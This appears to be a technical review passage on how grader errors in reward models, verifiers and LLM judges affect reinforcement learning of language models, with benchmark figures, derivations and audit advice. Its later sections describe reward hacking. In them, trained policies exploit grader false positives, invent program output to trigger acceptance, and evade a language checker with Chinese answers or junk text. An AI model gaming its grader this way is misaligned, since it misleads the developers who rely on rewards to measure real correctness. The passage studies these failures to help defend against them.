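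*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score with two answers. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. The best reward model in the original study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions. The average therefore overstates how well the model recognizes correct answers in the domains where a program could check them.

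*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored several judges on RewardBench 2, both in its original format and with the answers split into pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same Skywork series scored highest, and Qwen3-32B, a general language model acting as a judge, came second.

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Qwen3-32B | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best of four | 87.6% | 73.2% | 25% |
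| RewardBench 2, pairs | 95.0% | 82.7% | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 92.3% | 72.6% | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 76.4% | 61.5% | 50% |

These percentages can't be compared with a verifier's accuracy. A verifier must accept or reject a single answer. A reward model can rank every pair of answers to the same question correctly and still be unable to do this, because Bradley-Terry training sets no threshold for correctness. The model may score a wrong answer to one question above a correct answer to another, in which case no single threshold works for both questions.

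The RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers come closest to testing for a threshold. For a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The Skywork model in the original study scored 81.2% on these questions. However, the test only compares answers to the same question.

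### Converting pairwise accuracy into J

With some assumptions, pairwise accuracy does imply a value of J. The conversion below is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that a reward model's scores for wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its scores for correct answers follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The difference between a correct and a wrong answer's scores then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the correct answer wins with probability

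A = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To act as a verifier, the model needs a threshold. Halfway between the two means, at d/2, the error rates are equal and J is as large as it can be:

J = 2Φ(d / 2) − 1

Solving the first equation for d and substituting it into the second gives J from A.

| Pairwise accuracy | J | FPR and FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.37 | 32% each |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% each |
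| 95% | 0.76 | 12% each |
| 98.8% | 0.89 | 5.5% each |

A pairwise accuracy of 90% is further from a good verifier than it sounds, because it corresponds to a grader that accepts almost one wrong answer in five. Judging one answer is harder than comparing two because a comparison uses two scores, and the gap between their means is larger, relative to the noise, than the gap between one score's mean and the threshold for accepting an answer.

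A reward model needs a pairwise accuracy of about 98.8% to match the rule-based verifier's J of 0.89. Even then, the reward model accepts 5.5% of wrong answers, while the verifier accepts 0.9%. On questions with a 5% pass rate, 47% of the answers the reward model accepts would be correct, against 84% for the verifier. The reward model could use a stricter threshold to accept fewer wrong answers, but it would need a pairwise accuracy of 99.5% to match the verifier's rates of both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

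The normal assumption also predicts best-of-four scores, so *CLM-as-a-Judge* provides data that can partly test it. For the Skywork model, the assumption predicts 88% on best of four from 95.0% on pairs, and the measured score was 87.6%. For Qwen3-32B, it predicts 65% from 82.7% on pairs, but the measured score was 73.2%. Qwen3-32B may have scored higher than predicted because its errors are concentrated on some prompts. If a judge is perfect on some prompts and guesses on the rest, 82.7% on pairs implies 74% on best of four, close to the measured score. J would then be 2A − 1, or 0.65, instead of the 0.49 that the normal assumption gives.

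So the conversion can underestimate a judge whose failures are concentrated. If a judge were perfect on some questions and guessed on the rest, a pairwise accuracy of 94.5% would be enough to reach J = 0.89. But the conversion also assumes that one threshold suits every question, which may not be true of a model trained on pairs. It also assumes that the preferred answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, but two essays may both be good.

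### Two test sets called VerifyBench

Two research groups have each built a benchmark named VerifyBench. In both, the grader gives a verdict on a single answer and normally has access to a reference answer.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains reasoning problems from 41 sources, with answers from 22 language models. At least two people judged each answer. The main set has 1,000 questions, divided equally among four answer types (numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text), and each question has one correct and one wrong answer. Because half of the answers are correct, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

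The best grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b acting as a judge, was right on 95.85% of the answers, which gives a J of 0.92. Math-verify was right on 66.95%, a J of 0.34, although it reached a recall of 0.93 with almost perfect precision in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the answer types, since math-verify was 85.6% accurate on numbers but 51.6% on text, where guessing gives 50%. Matching math-verify on this set is therefore a much weaker result for a reward model than matching it on competition mathematics.

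Yan and colleagues also tested some judges without the reference answer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so its J dropped from 0.92 to 0.58. Most of the other judges lost between 5 and 19 percentage points. Since the questions and answers stayed the same, these drops directly measure how much the reference helps.

Reward models then scored the two answers to each question without seeing the reference, and the best model scored the correct answer higher 78% of the time. One model that scored 93.3% on RewardBench chose the correct answer in only 63.5% of these pairs. A high score on a general preference benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognize a correct solution.

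A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers on which five strong language models split three to two. Gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, a model fine-tuned for verification, tied for the top score of 87.9%. But 709 of the answers are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored barely above that, at 72.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored well below it, at 54.7%. Converting accuracy on this set to J requires knowing the two error rates.

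The other benchmark covers university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 of them with reference answers for *VerifyBench* and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer each. About 45% of its answers were correct. Agreement between annotators was 0.88 to 0.92. The grader saw either the final answer alone or the full response, which averaged 4,553 tokens, and its own output was limited to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. Under the 8-token limit, the judges that reason before answering never reached a verdict on the full responses.

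When given the full response and room to write, the general model Qwen3-14B was 91.1% accurate and accepted 93.7% of the correct answers. Together with the share of correct answers, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 11% and a J of about 0.83. The specialized verifier xVerify-9B-C was almost as accurate, at 90.9%. Its recall is uncertain because two of the paper's tables swap the figures for the largest and smallest xVerify models, but either figure gives a J of about 0.81, with fewer false positives and more false negatives than Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues also found that specialized verifiers were generally stricter than general models. Accuracy also varied by subject, and with the same setup xVerify-9B-C reached 96% in chemistry but 83% in mathematics.

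The next table puts the main results on one scale. The values for the rule-based verifiers tested by Huang and colleagues assume a 50% pass rate. The last three rows are much less certain than the rest because they use the normal conversion.

| Grader | Test | Sees a reference? | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rule-based verifier | Mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | 0.89 |
| math-verify | General science (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | 0.46 |
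| math-verify | VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | Yes | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | Yes | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | Yes | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | No | 0.58 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | RewardBench 2, pairs | No | 0.76 |
| Best reward model tested | VerifyBench pairs (Yan and colleagues) | No | 0.42 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | JudgeBench | No | 0.39 |

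Every grader above 0.8 had a reference answer. The graders without one are mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The large gap between the two Skywork rows shows how much the result depends on the choice of test.

### Auditing a grader before training

Since published scores vary so much with the test, a developer has to measure the grader on the answers that it will actually grade. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Combined with the lessons of the studies above, their advice leads to this procedure:

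1. Fix the grader's version, settings, prompt and output limit, and record them.
2. Sample answers from the policy that will be trained, including questions that it rarely solves.
3. Label each answer from a source more reliable than the grader, such as an answer key or a careful expert who hasn't seen the grader's verdict.
4. Count wrong answers accepted, correct answers rejected and missing verdicts separately. A checker that crashes on every wrong answer has accepted none of them, but it hasn't shown that it can recognize them either.
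5. Report each error rate with a 95% confidence interval, broken down by type of answer.
6. Repeat the measurement on answers from later in training.

The false positive rate usually needs the largest sample because it has to be very low. If a grader's true rate is f, the chance that it accepts none of n independent wrong answers is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A grader that accepts none of 300 wrong answers therefore has a false positive rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

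Smaller tests can make a checker look more reliable than it is. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a mathematics checker that accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers when it took the first number in the response. It accepted 28 after its developers required a marker before the final answer, and none after they also made its number parsing stricter. If the 120 cases were a random sample of a policy's wrong answers, the last result would still be compatible with the checker accepting 2.5% of wrong answers. On questions the policy answers correctly 5% of the time, that rate would make about a third of the rewarded answers wrong, even if the checker accepted every correct one.

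When there are errors, the Wilson interval, which Xin uses, is reliable even if the sample is small or errors are rare. Ten errors in 100 answers give a range of 5.5% to 17.4%, and 100 errors in 1,000 give a range of 8.3% to 12.0%. The sample size is the number of wrong answers for the false positive rate and the number of correct answers for the false negative rate. A policy with a 90% pass rate must produce about 3,000 answers to yield 300 wrong ones.

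Those 300 should come from different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which verifier failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although the question's difficulty may explain part of that correlation. The formula used earlier for panels of judges gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7, so eight such answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

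Errors in the labels also limit the audit. If the labeler mislabels 1% of answers, the audit can't reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. A sample of ordinary answers also can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the grader accept a wrong answer, and the phrase appears in one in 10,000 wrong answers. A sample of 300 wrong answers would miss it 97% of the time, yet training could make the phrase common. Developers therefore also need to try to fool the grader themselves.

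The third step of the procedure may be impossible for an essay or a research plan. The developer can compare the grader with experts, but this only measures agreement, and experts who judged research proposals agreed with each other barely more often than chance before discussing them. A panel of models can't replace the correct answer either, because comparing the grader with the panel won't reveal mistakes they share.

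A developer can still plant errors in a good essay, for example by reversing a conclusion or inventing a citation, and count how many the grader misses. This measures the error rate only for the kinds of flaw planted. An audit on checkable questions, with the answer key hidden from the grader, gives both the false positive and false negative rates for those questions. Neither test can establish the false positive rate on the policy's own essays, because that would require knowing which of them are bad.

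## How much random error training can absorb

An audit measures how often a grader errs, but not how those errors affect the policy. The simplest case is random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The policy can't learn to cause them, because no choice of words or method makes them more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that with random errors, training improves the policy if Youden's index, J, is above 0 and damages it if J is below 0.

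### From error rates to advantages

Take one question with pass rate p and a grader that gives accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0. Correct answers earn 1 − FNR on average, and wrong ones earn FPR. The average reward over all answers is

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + pJ

A reward that is always 0 or 1 and averages q has a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses are close to q and σ, so the expected advantages are

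correct answers: (1 − FNR − q) / σ = J(1 − p) / σ

wrong answers: (FPR − q) / σ = −Jp / σ

The gap between them is

J / σ

A perfect grader has J = 1 and σ = √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose the pass rate is 5%. With a perfect grader, σ is 0.218 and the gap is 4.59. If J is 0.8 and all the errors are false negatives, the grader rejects a fifth of the correct answers. The average reward falls from 0.05 to 0.04, σ falls to 0.196, and the gap is 4.08, or 89% of the noise-free gap. With the same J but only false positives, the grader accepts a fifth of the wrong answers. The average reward rises to 0.24, σ nearly doubles to 0.427, and the gap is 1.87, or 41% of its noise-free value.

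The policy produces nineteen wrong answers to this question for every correct one, so false positives add far more variation to the rewards than false negatives do. Dividing by σ then shrinks the useful part of the signal. For the same reason, false negatives do more harm on questions the policy nearly always solves.

| Pass rate | Share of noise-free gap, all errors false negatives | Errors split equally | All errors false positives |
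|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 26% | 20% |
| 5% | 89% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 41% | 50% | 89% |

Every entry in the table has J = 0.8. For GRPO variants that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the gap equals J, so every entry would be 80%.

The table also assumes large groups. Averaging over all possible groups of eight at a 5% pass rate gives 81% for false negatives and 66% for false positives. This gap is smaller than in the table because about two thirds of these groups contain no correct answer, so they provide no training signal even with a perfect grader.

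### Learning, drift and collapse

To see how the gap changes the pass rate, suppose the policy can give only one right answer and one wrong answer. Training adjusts the log-odds of the right one. The average update raises the log-odds by the learning rate η times p(1 − p) times the gap. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

change in p per step = η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

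Every factor except J is positive, so the pass rate rises toward 100% if J is above 0 and falls toward 0 if J is below 0. If J is 0, the pass rate has no average trend and only drifts with random variation in the samples. Rad and colleagues extended the result to policies with many right and wrong answers. This multiplies the rate of change by another positive factor, so the three outcomes stay the same. In the extended version, the right answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other right answers, even with a perfect grader.

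According to Rad and colleagues, training reaches the same final accuracy with any J above 0, but takes longer when J is lower. They estimate that a grader with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as one with no errors. This estimate leaves out σ. At a 5% pass rate in large groups, progress with J = 0.5 is initially 1.4 times slower if all the errors are false negatives and 4.6 times slower if they are all false positives.

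The derivation assumes random errors, large groups, and small updates computed on fresh answers from the current policy. It also assumes that the policy sometimes answers correctly, because a pass rate of exactly 0 never changes. Clipping doesn't affect the result if the updates are small enough.

The most important assumption for final accuracy is that training has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the usual form of GRPO has one. Rad and colleagues showed that with this penalty, training settles where the reward signal and the penalty balance. A noisier grader weakens the reward signal, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long training lasts. Noise also lowers final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, because the policy learns more slowly.

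### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then changed the verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. They repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

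The last column of the table gives the theory's predicted gap for groups of eight, as a share of the noise-free gap. The calculation treats every problem as having a 12.8% pass rate, which is a simplification.

| J | FPR | FNR | Held-out problems solved | Share of noise-free gain | Predicted share of noise-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
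| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −158% | −8% |

The theory correctly predicts the order of the settings, including the two with J = 0.3. But it predicts only a slow decline at J = −0.1, where the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest this was partly because the training software gave a reward of 0 to answers that ran past the length limit. A deteriorating policy may write more of these answers, which would lower J further. The experiment's 1,410 steps were too few to test whether noisy and noise-free training end at the same accuracy.

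In an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), reported by Gupta and Joshi, training absorbed even more noise than this. The researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which corresponds to J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The theory describes the average update, and when that is small, random fluctuations around it may still make a policy collapse.

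Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together, which does less harm than flipping each answer's reward separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two methods with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, using 374 for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The researchers flipped 10% of the results in four ways and drew new flips each time a problem came up. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

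| What flips together | Runs | Final validation score |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 4 | 0.884 |
| All results for all answers in a group | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test's results for all answers in a group | 2 | 0.881 |
| All test results for one answer | 2 | 0.863 |
| Nothing: each result flips separately | 2 | 0.852 |

Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A. For symmetric flips, J is 1 − 2f, so the signal is multiplied by exactly J, and σ doesn't grow. Groups with only wrong answers stay harmless, because their rewards are still equal after the flip. If each answer is instead flipped independently with a probability of 10%, the grader accepts at least one answer in 57% of all-wrong groups of eight, and GRPO then reinforces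 a wrong answer.

With whole-group flips, Plesner and colleagues found average late scores within 1 point of the noise-free 0.890 at the rates they tested up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The differences up to 30% are small and were measured on few problems. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't prove that 20% noise is harmless. Plesner and colleagues also never flipped the penalty for failing to produce a block of code, so part of the signal was free of noise.

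Results were similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The score was 0.540 before training, and the best score during training was 0.600 without flips and 0.603 with 30% whole-group flips. Each setting was run once.

The training setup also affects how much noise a policy tolerates. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs penalized the policy for moving away from the reference policy but did not use clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

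### Wrong labels that match the policy's mistakes

A wrong answer key produces errors that are not random. On a mislabeled question, the checker rejects every correct answer, so its false negative rate is 100%. It accepts those wrong answers that match the label. If they make up a share m of the policy's wrong answers, the false positive rate is m and

J = 1 − m − 1 = −m

If a question's label is a wrong answer that the policy never produces, J is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. If the label is the policy's most common mistake, J is clearly negative and training reinforces the mistake. An average over the whole dataset doesn't show these differences. When 30% of labels are wrong, J is 1 on most questions and zero or negative on the rest, whereas randomly flipping 30% of verdicts gives J = 0.4 on every question. A wrong label also produces the same wrong verdict each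 time the question comes up, while fresh random flips partly cancel out.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the damage from such labels. They started from mathematics problems that earlier researchers had labeled with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Many of these labels were actually right, because a problem had several valid answers or the checker hadn't recognized an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using a rule-based checker and a judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with labels that really were wrong.

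They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose mistakes had supplied the wrong labels. With only wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong labels, the drop grew with the share of wrong ones, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, so "destructive" describes the high rates better than the low ones.

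The training records support the idea that the policy was relearning its own mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied. The share of problems it could solve in several attempts was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's, while training on correct labels raised that share.

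Human labeling errors can also weaken the trained model. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Few datasets have so many errors, so the losses from training on other datasets would probably be smaller.

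A general reward model has no answer key, but it can make the same kind of error. The judges studied by Zhou and colleagues tended to solve the problem themselves. If a judge does this and makes the same mistake as the policy, it is in effect using a wrong key taken from the policy's own answers. Shared mistakes are most likely when the two models are closely related. Experiments with random flips therefore overstate how much error a policy can tolerate from a reward model.

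### Why there is no universal accuracy threshold

An experiment by Yan and colleagues seems to show how accurate a grader must be before training on it is safe. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using math-verify and four judges as graders, all with reference answers. The policy improved significantly with Qwen3-4B, which is 92.0% accurate on their VerifyBench test, and with gpt-oss-20b. They report that weaker judges "may even degrade" the policy. The weaker judges they tested were Qwen3-1.7B, at 81.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B, at 61.0%.

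On this test, accuracies of 81.1% and 61.0% correspond to J values of 0.62 and 0.22. If the judges' errors had been random and as common in training as on the test, both judges would have improved the policy. Plesner and colleagues got results nearly as good as training without noise at J = 0.6. The harm must have come from something that test accuracy doesn't capture, such as a higher error rate on this policy's answers or errors that the policy learned to cause. These results therefore don't show that a grader needs an accuracy somewhere between 81% and 92%.

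Conversely, a less accurate verifier can still work well in training. Math-verify scores lower on VerifyBench than Qwen3-1.7B, but training with it on competition problems more than doubled the policy's average score in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. Those problems mostly have numerical answers, which math-verify checks much better than text. No single accuracy number can serve as a threshold, because the threshold would have to vary with the type of answer, the direction of the errors and the policy's pass rate.

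Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with a judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With Qwen3 30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's validation score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With Qwen3 4B, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but more of the results that the 4B judge accepted were wrong. This is consistent with false positives lowering the validation scores, although there was only one run per judge and each judge graded a different policy's answers. Random errors with a positive J wouldn't explain why the validation score fell as the 4B judge's scores rose.

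### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, not how far apart it scores them. A reward model that always scores right answers 0.51 and wrong answers 0.50 ranks them perfectly. Suppose a second model makes random errors, with J = 0.8, so its average scores for right and wrong answers differ by 0.8. If training uses raw scores, the push toward right answers is proportional to this difference, so learning is initially 80 times as fast with the second model.

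Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). When a reward model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, the reward has low variance and training is slow, even if the model ranks the answers perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more variance can therefore produce a better policy with the same amount of training. The variance depends on the answers being scored, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

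GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes up for a narrow range but also magnifies variation unrelated to correctness. The gap in expected advantage between right and wrong answers is the difference between their average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If those averages differ by 0.01 and tone or formatting makes scores vary by about 0.1, the gap is only 0.1, compared with 2 for a perfect grader at a 50% pass rate. Assuming normally distributed scores, such a reward model would pick the right answer in only about 53% of right-wrong pairs sampled from this policy. It could still do well on a benchmark whose answers differ more in quality.

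Even with a perfect verifier (J = 1), a policy learns slowly from questions where the rewards rarely vary. The change in the pass rate is then η[p(1 − p)]^1.5, which is about twelve times as large at a 50% pass rate as at 5%. A developer can therefore speed up training by choosing questions that the policy solves about half the time.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

If J is 0, training should produce no systematic improvement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) seemed to contradict this when it reported that some Qwen models got better at mathematics after training on random rewards, and also after training on labels that were supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang report that these labels raised MATH-500 scores by as much as 24 points, and that the result was within 5 points of training on correct labels.

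Shao and colleagues proposed that the models had already learned useful ways of reasoning before this training, and that almost any reward could bring them out. Clipping may explain how. If GRPO's upper limit is 20%, clipping stops an update from raising a word's probability further once it has grown by a fifth. A word that already has a 90% probability can never grow that much, so the limit restrains only less likely words. With random rewards, the other increases and decreases in probability cancel on average, leaving the small bias that clipping creates toward the policy's existing habits. Strengthening those habits helps if they are good, which could explain why the effect depends on the model. Rad and colleagues leave this bias out of their derivation because it is negligible when J is well above 0 and the updates are small.

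Zhu and Kang dispute the result for wrong labels. They started with the same dataset, removed the labels that were actually right, and found that training on the rest was no better than rewarding the format alone. The correct labels explain much of the gain from supposedly wrong labels, but not the gain from random rewards, which don't use labels.

Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, replacing each answer key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, possibly because nearly every answer that matched such a label was wrong. In a group of sixteen, a single rewarded answer gets an advantage of +3.87, so even rare matches cause large updates in the wrong direction. Random rewards don't have this bias, because a coin flip is equally likely to reward a right or a wrong answer.

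The gains from random rewards don't seem to be general. Qwen2.5-3B improved by only 0.6 points on programming problems when Rad and colleagues set J to 0, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on half of the questions. Still, a Qwen model's improvement in mathematics is weak evidence that a new reward model works. A developer can check by repeating the training twice, once with coin-flip rewards and once with rewards for format alone. Only improvement beyond both runs is evidence that the reward model tells right answers from wrong ones.

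## Errors that the trained model learns to exploit

Most real graders err in patterns that the policy can learn to exploit, whereas a coin-flip reward has no such pattern. For example, if a grader tends to accept wrong answers that end with a confident summary, the policy can earn more reward by writing confident summaries. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. An average error rate measured before training is a poor guide to such errors, because training changes how often the policy gives each kind of answer.

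### How one answer in a thousand can take over

Suppose one answer in a thousand is an exploit, meaning a wrong answer that the grader always accepts. The rest are genuine attempts, which the grader always judges correctly, and half of them are right. In a simplified form of training, the developer discards the rejected answers in each round and trains the policy to reproduce the mix that remains. The round keeps every exploit but only half of the genuine attempts, so the ratio of exploits to genuine attempts doubles.

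| Round | Exploits | Average reward | Correct answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 52% | 48% | 6% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 1% | 98% |

At the start, the grader's J is 0.998, far above the 0.89 of a typical rule-based verifier in mathematics. An audit of 300 wrong answers would still have a 55% chance of missing the exploit. After ten rounds, the average reward has risen by 50%, but the policy gives half as many correct answers.

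If genuine attempts succeed with probability q, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to genuine attempts by 1/q. Exploits therefore spread fastest on hard questions, where q is low. When q is 5%, exploits make up 89% of answers after three rounds.

In real training, GRPO changes rare behavior slowly, because its average update to the log-odds of a behavior with share x contains the factor x(1 − x), which is about 0.001 here. A round in the table can therefore correspond to many training steps, but long runs include that many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million answers, so an exploit used in 0.1% of them would have 5,300 chances to be reinforced.

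An exploit takes over only if it spreads faster than the policy learns the task, because genuine attempts also improve during training. If their success rate climbs from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points per round, the ratio of exploits to genuine attempts grows only 6.6-fold. The exploit then levels off at 0.7% of answers, because it no longer earns more reward than a genuine attempt.

This can happen even if the policy has no information about the grader. The same arithmetic appears in evolutionary theory as the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives that equation for a population whose members copy one another and are more likely to copy a member with a high payoff.

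### Overoptimization in earlier reward models

Researchers measured this kind of failure in RLHF before reasoning models existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could get the true score of any answer. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences and then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

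They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the proxy picks the best of n answers, it fitted

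R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how well the proxy works at first and β how quickly it stops working. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score falls back to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Where the peak falls depends strongly on the quality of the proxy, and raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4.

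In the experiments, larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores. But a developer can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop, because fitting α and β requires gold scores, which a real project lacks. The gold model was also only a stand-in for people.

Later work has found similar divergence with pass-or-fail rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which answers were rewarded for matching the majority answer in their group. Within about 260 steps, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the average reward kept rising. According to theoretical work they cite, the maximum accuracy of answers selected by an imperfect verifier depends on how many correct answers the verifier still accepts when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong ones. Small-scale measurements can't predict this maximum. Gupta and Joshi found no theory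 of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

The clearest evidence on pass-or-fail graders comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add known errors to the grading and still track how many answers were right. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly on one attempt.

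| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
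| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The policy learned to avoid the formatting that the checker rejected, then learned arithmetic as usual. It still learned when the checker rejected every answer in English, which made J close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive text that caused errors in the language detector. Random errors with a J that close to zero would have left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

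Systematic false positives caused training to plateau or collapse. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. The answers within nearly every group then received equal rewards, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. The policies kept their existing arithmetic ability, because training toward approximately correct values doesn't conflict with training toward exact ones.

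The two keywords had different effects because the policy behaved differently with each. It opened its answer with "Certainly" and then worked through the sum mostly correctly, but with "python" it wrote something resembling a program and invented the program's output. Qwen's 0.6% is its score at the end of the "python" run, well below the untrained model's 20.6%. The 85.6% comes from a separate run with a faultless checker.

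Egashira and colleagues identified two quantities that predict the damage, both measurable before training. One is how often the trigger appears in the untrained model's answers. The other, which they call conditional advantage, measures whether answers with the trigger tend to be better or worse than other answers to the same question:

C(t) = average of A* over all answers that contain trigger t

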